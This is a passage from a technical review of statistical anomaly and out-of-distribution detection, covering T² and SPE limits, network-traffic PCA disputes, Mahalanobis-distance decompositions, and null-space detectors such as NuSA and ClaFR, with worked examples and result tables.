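Suppose that normal readings have mean zero and variances of 9 and 4 along the two kept directions, and a variance of 0.04 along the one discarded direction. With a large training set, the 95% limit for T² is 5.99. For SPE, the sums are $\theta_1$ = 0.04, $\theta_2$ = 0.0016 and $\theta_3$ = 0.000064, so $h_0$ is 1/3 and Jackson and Mudholkar's limit is 0.150. The scaled chi-squared distribution, with *g* = 0.04 and *h* = 1, gives a limit of 0.154. This distribution is exact here because only one direction is discarded.

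| Reading | T² | SPE | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 | None |
| (12, 0, 0) | 16 | 0 | T² |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | SPE |

The reading (6, 0, 0) is six times as far from the mean as (0, 0, 1), but it raises no alarm because it is only two standard deviations from the mean along the first axis, while (0, 0, 1) is five standard deviations away along the third. Doubling the first reading to (12, 0, 0) raises the T² alarm and leaves SPE at zero.

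### Which faults SPE can detect

Dunia and Qin, working on fault diagnosis in chemical engineering in the late 1990s, described a fault as a displacement of size *f* along a fixed direction *ξ* of length 1. The readings during the fault are then *x* = *x*\* + *fξ*, where *x*\* stands for what the sensors would have shown otherwise. Let $\tilde\xi$ be the part of *ξ* outside the principal subspace and *δ* the square root of the SPE limit. If *x*\* is itself within the limit, the fault is certain to raise an SPE alarm when

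$$f > \frac{2\delta}{\lVert\tilde\xi\rVert}.$$

The factor of 2 covers the worst case, in which the normal residual has length *δ* and points the opposite way. The fault must then cancel that residual and produce one longer than *δ*. In the example, *δ* is about 0.39, so a fault along the third axis is certain to raise an alarm if its size exceeds 0.78. If $\tilde\xi$ has a length of 0.1, that threshold rises to 7.8. Smaller faults may also raise an alarm, but the condition doesn't guarantee it. A fault that lies entirely within the principal subspace never changes SPE. *Fault Reconstruction Approach in Principal Component Subspace* (Wang and Jiang, 2004) notes that some sensor and process faults are of this kind and that only T² detects them.

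Automatic control also affects which statistic detects a fault. The Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers often use to compare monitoring methods, includes a fault in which the temperature of the reactor's cooling water changes suddenly. The controller adjusts the coolant flow until the reactor returns to its normal temperature. Most readings then look normal, but the coolant flow no longer fits the rest, which should mainly increase SPE. *OperAItor* includes controller outputs among its 42 variables so that the monitor can detect such compensation.

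### Combining the two statistics

Yue and Qin, in *Reconstruction-based fault identification using a combined index* (2001), merge the two charts into one. They divide each statistic by its own limit and add the results:

$$\varphi = \frac{\text{SPE}}{\text{SPE}_{\lim}}+\frac{T^2}{T^2_{\lim}}.$$

The limit for *φ* comes from another scaled chi-squared distribution, and in the example it is about 1.57. The reading (6, 2, 0.36) has a T² of 5 and an SPE of 0.13, both just below their limits, but its combined index of 1.68 raises an alarm. The reading (7.5, 0, 0) has a T² of 6.25, which exceeds the limit, but its combined index of 1.04 raises no alarm. The index is therefore better at detecting faults that affect both statistics moderately, and worse at detecting a fault that affects only one. *Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC* (2019) uses the index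 for sensor faults in building ventilation, to settle cases where T² and SPE disagree.

A single index also hides which statistic has changed. When an alarm sounds, engineers want to know which sensors are responsible. SPE is the sum of the sensors' squared residuals, so each sensor's contribution is its squared residual. T² can also be split into contributions, though less directly, because each kept direction mixes many sensors. *Statistical Process Monitoring of Functional Linear Models* (2026) computes contributions to both statistics and gives each contribution its own limit.

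### The dispute over network traffic

Lakhina, Crovella and Diot (2004), in *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies*, borrowed SPE from chemical engineering to find sudden surges and drops in internet traffic. Network operators routinely measure the total traffic on each link, but a surge between two cities can be hard to see on any one of the several links it crosses. Traffic on all links follows the same daily rhythm, and in backbone networks with 41 or 49 links, three or four principal directions captured most of the variance. A surge adds traffic only along its own route, which breaks the common pattern and raises SPE.

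They kept four directions and used Jackson and Mudholkar's limit at 99.9%. To check the alarms, they searched detailed traffic records for large anomalies using two other methods. One compared the traffic with regular cycles, such as daily and weekly cycles, and the other compared it with a forecast from recent values. Each week of data had 1,008 ten-minute intervals.

| Data | Found (cycles) | False alarms | Found (forecast) | False alarms |
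|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint, July | 9 of 9 | 1 of 999 | 4 of 5 | 6 of 1,003 |
| Sprint, August | 7 of 11 | 0 of 997 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 1,004 |
| Abilene, April | 5 of 6 | 10 of 1,002 | 2 of 3 | 13 of 1,005 |

These are small numbers of anomalies, and Lakhina and colleagues decided what counted as large by looking for a sharp bend in the ranked sizes. In a larger test, they added artificial surges to each flow at every time of day. SPE detected 93% of the large surges on Sprint and 90% on Abilene. It also flagged 15% and 5% of the small ones, which they wanted it to ignore. Surges of a given size were harder to detect in high-traffic flows, because these flows vary more and so have more influence on the principal directions, which leaves less of a surge in the residual.

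Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, ran the same software on newer data from Abilene and from Geant, a European research network. They measured how evenly the traffic was spread over addresses and ports instead of its volume, and they checked alarms by hand. When they grouped Geant's traffic by the router where it entered, the share of alarms that were false varied between 3.1% and 15.8% for *k* from 2 to 6. When they grouped it by input link, raising *k* from 6 to 8 increased the share from 9.2% to 31.6%.

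No rule for choosing *k* worked reliably. Lakhina and colleagues had kept directions until they reached one with a deviation of more than three standard deviations, but on one of the new datasets this rule would have kept none. The image detectors of Guan and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues were far less sensitive to *k*, but they also used the logits.

Some of the false alarms may not have been due to PCA. Ringberg and colleagues counted alarms on very small flows as false, reasoning that operators wouldn't care about them. They also acknowledge that the method for tracing an alarm to a particular flow probably inflated the number of false alarms. On Geant, it attributed 70% of the alarms to a single router.

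Their other main objection is that an anomaly in the training data can contaminate the principal subspace. On 15 November 2005, an outage left 75 of Geant's 77 input links without traffic, but the detector raised alarms for fewer than 13% of the links. The outage was part of the data used to fit PCA, and it added so much variance that the principal subspace included it.

In the earlier example, adding one reading of (0, 0, 100) to 999 normal readings raises the variance along the third axis from 0.04 to about 10, which is more than the 9 along the first axis. With *k* = 2, PCA now keeps the first and third axes and drops the second, so ordinary variation along the second axis counts as residual. The fault (0, 0, 1), whose SPE was more than six times the limit, now has an SPE of about zero and a T² below 0.1.

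The outlier also has an SPE of about zero, but its T² is around 995, so a T² chart would have flagged it. This supports the reply by Camacho and colleagues, who argue that the problems come from adopting only part of the engineers' method. Lakhina and colleagues looked for anomalies only in the residual and fitted PCA to data that could contain anomalies. Process engineers monitor both statistics and calibrate in two phases. In phase I they look for unusual readings in past data, trace the causes and correct them. In phase II they fit the model to the cleaned data and monitor new readings with it.

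The two-phase method requires someone who can recognise and explain anomalies before there is a working detector. That is easier with a few dozen sensors in a plant than with a large network. Outliers too small to stand out can still distort the fit. The method also does not determine *k*, which Camacho and colleagues say depends on the application. *Applying PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* instead uses the correlations between different measurements at one router, rather than between locations.

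Extreme readings have a large influence on ordinary PCA because variance depends on squared deviations. Robust versions of PCA reduce that influence. Contamination can also be deliberate. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied attackers who manipulate the training traffic so that a PCA detector misses a later attack, and developed a defence against this manipulation.

### Choosing between the statistics

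Camacho and colleagues report that SPE is widely considered a better detector than T². *Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC* makes a similar claim, on the grounds that T² mostly reflects changes in normal operation. Some systems nevertheless rely on T². *A Data-Driven Framework for Unsupervised Monitoring of Transmission Systems* (2026), a case study of vehicle transmissions at Ford, applies it to kernel PCA coordinates. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* recommends using SPE and T² charts together.

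Running both charts increases the number of false alarms. For Gaussian data the two statistics are independent, so two charts with a false alarm rate of 5% each have a combined rate of 9.75%. *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* raises an alarm if either statistic exceeds its limit, and splits the accepted total false alarm rate equally between the charts. *OperAItor* confirms a fault only when at least one statistic exceeds its limit for three samples in a row. If false alarms occurred independently in 1% of samples, the probability of three in a row on the same chart would be one in a million. Successive samples from a plant are usually correlated, so the real reduction is smaller. With a sample every half minute, the rule also delays each alarm by at least a minute.

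Both charts can miss a small but lasting shift because they compare each sample with the limits separately. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) notes this weakness for T² and describes charts that average over recent samples, so evidence of a small shift can build up.

The residual from a shared subspace can miss features halfway between two class clusters. Adding T² doesn't help, because these features can also lie close to the overall mean. The same problem occurs in a plant that alternates between two products. *Monitoring multimode processes* addresses it by computing the statistics separately for each operating mode, much as the Mahalanobis score uses a separate mean for each class.

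## How the residual relates to distance scores

T² measures displacement along the kept principal directions, and SPE measures it along the discarded ones. The Mahalanobis distance uses all the directions, and its square is the sum of T² and a reweighted form of SPE.

### Splitting the Mahalanobis distance

Take a single mean *μ* for all training features. The covariance matrix factorises as *Σ* = *VΛVᵀ*, where the columns of *V* are all *d* eigenvectors and *Λ* has the eigenvalues on its diagonal, so the inverse is *VΛ⁻¹Vᵀ*. If $t_i$ is the coordinate of *h* − *μ* along the *i*-th eigenvector, the squared distance is

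$$(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu) = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{t_i^2}{\lambda_i} = T^2 + \sum_{i>k}\frac{t_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

SPE is the last sum without the division, $\sum_{i>k} t_i^2$, so it gives all the discarded directions the same weight.

Suppose two discarded directions have variances of 1 and 0.01. A displacement of 0.5 along either one adds 0.25 to SPE. Along the second direction, that is five standard deviations, but it is hard to detect in SPE because ordinary variation along the first direction already contributes 1 on average. The squared Mahalanobis distance rises by 0.25 for the first direction and by 25 for the second.

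Each term $t_i^2/\lambda_i$ averages exactly 1 over the training features. With 512 dimensions and *k* = 9, the discarded directions therefore contribute 503 of the average total of 512. In a high-dimensional feature space with a small principal subspace, the Mahalanobis distance is mostly a weighted residual.

Probabilistic PCA, which Tipping and Bishop introduced in 1999, lies between the two. It models each feature as a Gaussian point in a *k*-dimensional subspace plus noise that has the same variance *σ*² in every direction. The maximum-likelihood estimate of *σ*² is the average of the discarded eigenvalues, and the squared Mahalanobis distance under the fitted model is

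$$T^2 + \frac{\text{SPE}}{\sigma^2}.$$

In the example, *σ*² is 0.505, so the displacement of 0.5 adds about 0.5 to the score along either direction. This model treats the discarded directions alike, as SPE does, but it sets how much SPE counts relative to T². Yue and Qin's combined index instead makes SPE and T² count about equally, however many directions each covers.

### Class means and nearest neighbours

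The Mahalanobis score of Lee and colleagues uses the closest class mean and the within-class covariance. This mainly changes the part inside the principal subspace, where the score, unlike T², can detect a feature halfway between two class clusters. If the clusters are centred at −5 and +5, each with variance 1, the squared distance of such a feature from either class mean is 25.

Measuring distance from class means instead of the overall mean may not change the part of the score outside the principal subspace. The overall covariance is the within-class covariance plus the covariance of the class means. If the principal subspace contains all the class means, the second term is zero along the discarded directions. A feature's displacement along those directions is then also the same from every class mean as from the overall mean, so both versions of the score have the same weighted residual.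 This condition is easy to meet on CIFAR-10, because the ten class means span at most nine dimensions once the overall mean is subtracted. It can fail when a network has fewer feature dimensions than classes, because the class means may then span the whole feature space.

Nearest-neighbour distance assumes neither a subspace nor a Gaussian, but it is related to the residual. If the training features filled the principal subspace densely and never left it, the training feature closest to a test feature would be almost exactly the test feature's projection, and the distance between them would be close to the residual length. Where the training features leave gaps in the subspace, the distance is larger than the residual, so this score can also detect a test feature that lies between two clusters. Like SPE, it weights all directions equally. In a high-dimensional space, even close neighbours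 differ along many noisy directions, and these differences can hide a small displacement along a direction where the training data hardly varies.

### Which directions carry the signal

Lee and colleagues motivated their score by noting that a classifier built from Gaussians with a shared covariance has the same form as a softmax classifier. The distance to the closest class would then be a kind of classification confidence. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this explanation in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) by computing the distance along only some of the principal directions. They used the 512-dimensional features of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers from SVHN as OOD data.

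| Score | Directions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, class means | All 512 | 93.92% |
| Mahalanobis, class means | 10 to 512 | 94.05% |
| Mahalanobis, class means | 1 to 9 | 88.09% |
| Mahalanobis, single mean | All 512 | 93.92% |
| Mahalanobis, single mean | 10 to 512 | 93.94% |
| Euclidean distance from the mean | All 512 | 89.33% |

Detection did not get worse when the nine principal components with the greatest variance were dropped, or when the class labels were ignored. A logistic regression on those nine components alone reached 94.1% classification accuracy, the same as on all 512, while one on the other 503 reached only 20.5%. Kamoi and Kobayashi conclude that the score relies mainly on information that the classifier hardly uses.

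The experiment doesn't show how much dividing by variance contributes, because it doesn't include an unweighted residual over directions 10 to 512. The Euclidean distance in the table is unweighted, but it includes the first nine directions, whose large variance can outweigh the rest. The 88.09% result also shows that the leading directions themselves carry a good deal of signal.

Their larger tests, which used Lee and colleagues' full method with several layers and perturbed inputs, give less clear evidence that the two versions are equivalent. The detectors were tuned on house numbers and tested on LSUN scenes. The single mean had an AUROC of 76.7% against the other version's 43.4% for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, but 93.0% against 98.4% for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. If the distance and the softmax use different information, combining them should help. Adding the softmax-based detector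 ODIN raised the single-mean score from 71.6% to 84.5% for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, but lowered it from 76.7% to 56.4% for the CIFAR-100 ResNet.

The relative Mahalanobis score, which Ren and colleagues proposed in 2021 for near-OOD data, subtracts the single-mean distance from the class-wise distance. When the principal subspace contains the class means, the weighted residual is the same in both distances and cancels. In *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared it with the ordinary Mahalanobis score on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. The relative score raised AUROC on the two near-OOD sets, from 82.58% to 86.12% on NINCO and from 70.44% to 75.47% on SSB-hard, but lowered it from 93.57% to 83.92% on Textures. On three medical tasks it averaged 62.87%, against 83.51% for the ordinary score. These results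 fit the view that the residual matters most for images that look unlike the training data and adds mostly noise when only the object class is new.

*MahaVar* also uses the distances to the other classes, through their variance across classes. A residual term that is the same for all classes cancels from this variance too.

### Weighting the residual by its own covariance

The second part of the Mahalanobis distance can also serve as a score by itself. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, apply the idea to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. Theirs takes the features of a frozen vision transformer, passes them through a bottleneck of 128 numbers, and produces a reconstruction $\hat h$. The residual is *r* = *h* − $\hat h$. They estimate its covariance $\Sigma_r$ on ID data and use the score

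$$S_{\text{MaRS}}(x) = r^\top \Sigma_r^{-1} r.$$

This would be exactly the weighted residual from the decomposition above if PCA replaced the autoencoder and the inverse were restricted to the discarded directions.

To see whether the weights help, Di Salvo and colleagues compared residuals on microscope images of tumour tissue (ID) and breast cell samples (OOD). For each principal direction of the ID residuals, they divided the average squared OOD residual by the average squared ID residual. This ratio was on average 1.64 times larger in the low-variance directions than in those that make up the first 90% of the variance, so OOD residuals were largest relative to ID residuals where ID residuals were small. However, this pair is easy to separate. The unweighted autoencoder error already had an AUROC of 99.87% on the group of far-OOD sets that includes these breast samples, which left the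 weights almost no room to improve detection.

The harder comparisons are more informative. The averages below cover three kinds of shift in tissue images, a shift from adult to child chest X-rays, and unfamiliar types of skin lesion.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder error, unweighted | 81.56% | 50.72% |
| Nearest neighbour | 83.79% | 47.88% |
| PCA residual, unweighted | 85.03% | 45.31% |
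| Mahalanobis++ | 85.34% | 43.59% |
| MaRS | 86.01% | 42.72% |

MaRS improved AUROC by 4.45 points over the plain autoencoder error, but by only about one point over the plain PCA residual. Much of the gain over the autoencoder therefore comes from fixing a weakness that PCA did not have. Mahalanobis++ slightly outperformed MaRS in two of the five comparisons. Di Salvo and colleagues report that the overall difference between MaRS and Mahalanobis++ is statistically significant, but they paired three runs of MaRS with three copies of the same Mahalanobis++ result, which overstates the amount of independent evidence.

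### The cost of small eigenvalues

Dividing by small variances requires good estimates of them. With few samples, the largest estimated eigenvalues tend to be too large and the smallest too small. A theorem by Marchenko and Pastur describes the effect. If all *d* directions have a true variance of 1, the eigenvalues estimated from *N* samples spread over approximately the range

$$\left(1-\sqrt{d/N}\right)^2 \quad\text{to}\quad \left(1+\sqrt{d/N}\right)^2.$$

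The skin-lesion data of Di Salvo and colleagues has 1,535 training images, and their smaller transformer produces 384 features. The formula then gives estimated variances from 0.25 to 2.25, so the Mahalanobis distance would weight some directions nine times as heavily as others, although all should count the same. With the larger transformer's 768 features, the factor is about 34. For 2,048 features and the 1.2 million images of ImageNet-1K, the variances range only from about 0.92 to 1.08. If there are fewer samples than dimensions, some estimated variances are zero and the covariance matrix has no inverse.

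Di Salvo and colleagues found that Mahalanobis++ generally performed worse with the larger transformer than with the small one, while MaRS did not. They suspect that unreliable covariance estimates are the cause. That can't be the whole explanation, because MaRS inverts a covariance matrix of the same size.

A common remedy is to add a small constant *ε* to every eigenvalue. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses *ε* = 0.00001 with features of length 1. Directions with a variance far above *ε* keep nearly the same weight. Those with a variance far below it all get a weight of about 1/*ε*, so the score behaves like a plain residual in those directions. Probabilistic PCA goes further and replaces all the discarded eigenvalues with their average. The average is easy to estimate, but using it loses the extra sensitivity to the directions with the least variance.

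### Why length normalisation repaired the Mahalanobis score

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* notes that early tests had found the Mahalanobis score unstable on ImageNet, although it worked well on CIFAR. Estimating the covariance from too few images was not the main problem on ImageNet. For example, Müller and Hein (2025) report in *Mahalanobis++* that, with NINCO as OOD data, the score had an FPR95 of 31.3% on one vision transformer and 58.2% on another, SwinV2-B, which was the better classifier.

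They traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors. If the features of a class follow a Gaussian distribution in about a thousand dimensions, their squared lengths should stay close to ‖*μ*‖² plus the sum of the covariance eigenvalues. The lengths in SwinV2-B varied far more than that, both within classes and between them. In the transformer where the score worked well, the lengths roughly matched the Gaussian prediction.

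The shared covariance matrix is an average over classes, so it fits them poorly when their features differ in length. Suppose class A has features about 10 units long, with a variance of 1 along some direction perpendicular to the class mean, and class B has features 30 units long, with a variance of 9. If the classes are equally large, the shared variance is 5. A displacement of 3 units then adds 1.8 to the score in either class, although it is three standard deviations for A and one for B. After the features are scaled to length 1, both classes have a variance of about 0.01, and the same displacement adds about 9 for A and 1 for B.

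In SwinV2-B, long features received high scores and short features low ones, regardless of whether the images were ID. Many OOD images had short features, so they were mistaken for ID images. The plain PCA residual has the same weakness, which Guan and colleagues addressed by dividing the residual by the feature's length. Müller and Hein scale every feature to length 1 before computing the means, the covariance and the score. For SwinV2-B, this cut FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across 44 ImageNet models and five OOD sets, average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and 41 of the models improved.

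Short features also explain why the original score can fail to reject images of a single colour or simple noise, which should be easy to detect. These images often activate the network only weakly, so their features are short. Müller and Hein counted a test on such images as failed when FPR95 reached 10%. On three models, the original score failed 5, 10 and 14 of 17 tests, and the normalised score failed none.

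Normalisation discards information, which can hurt detection when the lengths are already well behaved. On the transformer that already had a low error before normalisation, FPR95 on NINCO rose from 31.3% to 35.7%. MaRS also did worse on normalised features, but those came from the transformer's own final normalisation layer, which does more than set the length. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) make the amount of scaling adjustable by using *h*/‖*h*‖^*β*, where a *β* of 0 leaves the feature unchanged and a *β* of 1 gives it length 1. They choose *β* from the geometry of the ID features alone and report that this usually beats a fixed value.

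### Multiplying distance and residual

The detector that Krumpl and colleagues propose, PRISM, brings several of these ideas together. It averages the output of each selected layer over image positions, scales each resulting vector to length 1, and joins the vectors end to end. It then fits one PCA subspace, normally with 512 dimensions, to the joined features. Inside the subspace it computes the Mahalanobis distance to the closest class mean, $D_{\text{in}}^2$, and outside it the squared residual length. The score is their product:

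$$S_{\text{PRISM}}(x) = D_{\text{in}}^2(x)\,\lVert r(x)\rVert^2.$$

Like Guan and colleagues' fused score, the product has no weight to tune, because multiplying either factor by a constant leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged. But a small factor can cancel a large one. If an OOD input has four times the typical ID distance inside the subspace but a fifth of the typical residual, its product is 0.8 times the typical value, so it gets a lower OOD score than an ordinary ID input. Dividing each quantity by its typical value and adding the results would instead give this input a score of 4.2 and the ordinary one a score of 2.

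Krumpl and colleagues tested each factor alone on ImageNet-1K, medical images and industrial inspection photographs. The figures are AUROCs averaged over several OOD sets.

| Score | ImageNet-1K | Medical | Industrial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance inside the subspace | 89.94% | 91.42% | 95.21% | 92.19% |
| Residual | 76.39% | 95.72% | 93.82% | 88.64% |
| Product | 89.88% | 94.86% | 95.67% | 93.47% |

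The product was best on average, but the residual alone did better on the medical images, and the distance alone matched the product on ImageNet-1K. The product's main benefit is that the user doesn't need to know in advance which factor will work. Adding the two factors after normalising them gave an average of 93.24%, so whether PRISM multiplied or added them made little difference on this data. Scaling each layer mattered much more, as the average fell to 87.87% without it. Krumpl and colleagues attribute this drop to layers with large activations dominating the rest.

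In the main comparison with 22 other detectors, PRISM averaged 93.92% and Mahalanobis++ came second with 89.13%. Most of that lead came from the medical tasks, where PRISM scored 94.86% and Mahalanobis++ scored 84.09%. On ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, the two scored almost the same, but PRISM was behind on both near-OOD sets, with 68.82% against 75.44% on SSB-hard and 83.39% against 86.43% on NINCO. The averages include very dissimilar images that Krumpl and colleagues added to the standard benchmarks, such as handwritten digits for an ImageNet classifier. PRISM detected these almost perfectly.

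Most of PRISM's advantage comes from joining features from different layers. An ordinary Mahalanobis detector on the same joined features averaged 92.81%, against 88.37% for Mahalanobis++ on the last layer alone. Fitting a subspace and multiplying the subspace and residual parts added only 0.66 points.

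## Evidence in the null space of the classifier weights

PRISM and the other detectors above fit their subspaces to training features. The weights of a classifier's last layer also define a subspace on their own, and a detector that uses only the logits misses any part of a feature vector outside it.

### What the logits leave out

The weight vectors of the classes span the column space of *W*. Every feature is the sum of a part in the column space and a perpendicular part, which lies in the null space:

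$$h = h_W + h_\perp, \qquad W^\top h = W^\top h_W + W^\top h_\perp = W^\top h_W.$$

The logits depend only on $h_W$, and so does any score computed from them, including the maximum softmax probability and the energy score. Suppose two classes have weight vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and no bias. The features (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 12) then both have logits of 3 and 4. If the third coordinate is close to zero for every training feature, (3, 4, 12) is clearly unusual even though its logits are ordinary.

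The number of null directions is the feature dimension minus the rank of *W*, and the rank can't exceed the number of classes or the feature dimension. The table gives the count when the rank is as high as possible.

| Network and training data | Features | Classes | Null directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 512 | 10 | 502 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 512 | 100 | 412 |
| MobileNet-v2, ImageNet-1K | 1,280 | 1,000 | 280 |
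| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K | 2,048 | 1,000 | 1,048 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-1K | 768 | 1,000 | 0 |

These numbers are minimums, because a lower rank leaves more null directions. The last row is a vision transformer, whose 1,000 weight vectors can span all 768 dimensions. If they do, every change to the feature changes at least one logit.

*FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2024) points out that the energy score also barely changes along some directions of the column space. The singular values of *W* measure how strongly the logits respond along different directions. If the smallest is 0.01, a displacement of 10 along its direction moves the logit vector by only 0.1.

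They propose training with a penalty that raises the smallest singular value and an extra linear layer that shortens the feature before it reaches the classifier. For a detector trained with synthetic outliers on 100 ImageNet classes, these changes lowered average FPR95 from 39.98% to 35.93%. The extra layer can't recover the missing information by itself, because the logits still depend on at most 100 directions of the original feature, so any benefit from it must come from its effect on training.

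### Why the null space differs from the PCA residual space

The null space depends only on the weights, so it can differ from the PCA residual space, which depends only on how the training features vary. In the three-dimensional example, suppose the training features have standard deviations of 10, 1 and 5 along the three axes. With *k* = 2, PCA keeps the first and third axes, so the residual lies along the second axis, while the null space is the third.

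A displacement of 4 along the third axis is less than one standard deviation. It lengthens the null-space part but adds nothing to the PCA residual, so a null-space detector could flag an ordinary image. A displacement of 4 along the second axis is four standard deviations. It is detected by the PCA residual and changes one logit, but doesn't change the null-space part.

The two spaces can also have different sizes. The vision transformer in the table may have no null space, but PCA with *k* = 512 still leaves 256 residual directions.

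The spaces nearly coincide if the training features vary mainly along the directions that the weights use. Training favours this in two ways. The gradient of the usual classification loss with respect to a feature is *W*(*p* − *y*), where *p* contains the predicted probabilities and *y* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. This gradient lies in the column space, so the loss doesn't directly push features along null directions. The gradient with respect to a class's weight vector is a weighted sum of training features, so the weights gradually grow to resemble the features. Neither effect guarantees that ID features have no null-space component.

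*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) uses a different remainder, which is perpendicular only to the predicted class's weight vector. This remainder can still affect the other classes' logits.

### NuSA

Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, turned the decomposition into a detector called NuSA. It computes the share of a feature's length that lies in the column space. With the sign turned so that high values suggest OOD, the score is

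$$S_{\text{NuSA}}(x) = -\frac{\lVert QQ^\top h\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert},$$

where the columns of *Q* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the column space. The ratio is the cosine of the angle between the feature and that space. It is 1 for the feature (3, 4, 0) and 5/13, or 0.38, for (3, 4, 12).

Cook and colleagues were partly motivated by images that people would reject but a network accepts. They show a photograph before and after adding strong noise from the null space of a network's weights, and the network gives both versions the same output. This works exactly for the null space of the first layer. Such noise is harder to construct for later layers, because the nonlinear functions in between prevent the effects of image and noise from simply adding.

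Their method also changes training. It computes the ratio for the input $h_l$ of each fully connected layer *l* and adds the sum to the usual loss *L*:

$$L + \lambda\sum_l \frac{\lVert Q_lQ_l^\top h_l\rVert}{\lVert h_l\rVert}.$$

Here *λ* is the weight of the extra term, set to 0.1 in the experiments. The printed formulas conflict. Minimising this loss lowers the ratio for training inputs, but the test procedure rejects inputs with a low ratio. One of the signs may be a misprint.

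Cook and colleagues took features from a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and passed them to a small network with one hidden layer. They trained the small network on two to nine of the ten classes and used the rest as outliers, which gives 1,012 possible splits. The extra term hardly affected classification accuracy.

The outlier detection results are averages over all 252 splits with five known classes. NuSA beat several standard detectors but lost to three. Two of these, nearest-neighbour distance and the local outlier factor, use the distances between neighbouring points, and the third uses the angles between points. In one split examined more closely, NuSA's average scores for known and unknown classes seemed further apart than those of the other detectors, but the scores within each group varied so much that the groups overlapped.

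The test was also easier than real OOD detection in one respect. The Wide-ResNet had been trained on all ten classes, so its features already distinguished the "unknown" classes from the known ones.

Wang and colleagues later applied the ratio to BiT, without the training term, and obtained an AUROC of 95.50% on Textures. The best score based on logits or probabilities reached 86.92%, so the null space contained much of the evidence those scores lacked. The PCA residual reached 97.66%, but it is a length rather than a ratio, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of directions.

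NuSA has been less reliable on other networks. Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, report an AUROC of 80.86% on Textures for a ResNet-50 but 44.60% on iNaturalist, which is below chance. That network may be unusual, since energy's AUROC averaged about 50% with it on four OOD collections, compared with 86.17% on the same collections with Guan and colleagues' ResNet-50. Ben Ammar and colleagues also list NuSA results for transformers with 768 features and 1,000 classes. If the weights have full rank, these results can't come from the plain ratio, which would be 1 for every input.

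### ClaFR

Fitting PCA requires training features, which a user may not have if the data is private. NuSA's ratio needs only the weights, and a newer detector, ClaFR, refines this approach. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compute the singular value decomposition

$$W = A\,D\,B^\top,$$

where the columns of *A* are perpendicular directions in feature space and the diagonal of *D* holds the singular values in decreasing order. ClaFR keeps the first *m* columns of *A*, choosing *m* so that their singular values make up about 90% of the total. It then scales the feature to length 1 and measures the length of its projection onto these columns:

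$$S_{\text{ClaFR}}(x) = -\frac{\lVert A_m^\top h\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

This score ranks inputs in the same order as the reconstruction error of the scaled feature. If *m* equals the rank of *W*, the score is the same as NuSA's. ClaFR therefore differs from the plain NuSA ratio only in dropping the directions to which the logits respond weakly. Dropping them also lets ClaFR work on a network whose null space is empty.

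On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, ClaFR had the highest average AUROC of the 11 detectors compared. The table compares it with energy and NECO, a PCA-based score described below. The averages in the table were recomputed from the rows because some of the published ones are slightly off.

| OOD set | Energy | NECO | ClaFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 88.89% | 92.49% | 95.66% |
| iNaturalist | 94.17% | 95.17% | 95.37% |
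| SUN | 88.91% | 88.40% | 90.06% |
| Places | 82.70% | 86.25% | 86.58% |
| ImageNet-O | 70.38% | 71.65% | 78.42% |
| Average | 85.01% | 86.79% | 89.22% |

Most of ClaFR's lead over NECO comes from ImageNet-O and Textures. The ResNet-50 was trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls features of the same class together and may make them fit a small subspace better. On a MobileNet-v2 with standard published weights, ClaFR averaged 83.63%, only 0.78 points ahead of the next detector. That network has far fewer null directions, so the smaller lead could be due to either that or the difference in training. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ClaFR led by less than 0.3 points.

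Results changed little when the retained share of the singular values was between 80% and 95%. ClaFR took about 0.012 milliseconds per image and 12 MiB of storage. Like the PCA detector, it needs far less time and storage than nearest-neighbour search.

### What neural collapse predicts

ClaFR assumes that the classifier weights describe where ID features lie. This is exactly true in the limiting case of neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in networks that continue training after they classify every training image correctly. As a network collapses, features gather at their class means and those means spread out evenly. The weight vector of each class also aligns with its centred class mean (the class mean minus the overall mean), and the classifier ends up choosing the class whose mean is closest to the feature.

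The even spread determines the angle between the centred means. Let the centred means all have length *r*, with the same angle *θ* between every pair. If the classes are equally large, these vectors add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is

$$Cr^2 + C(C-1)r^2\cos\theta = 0, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \cos\theta = -\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

For three classes the angle is 120 degrees and the means form an equilateral triangle. For ten classes it is about 96 degrees.

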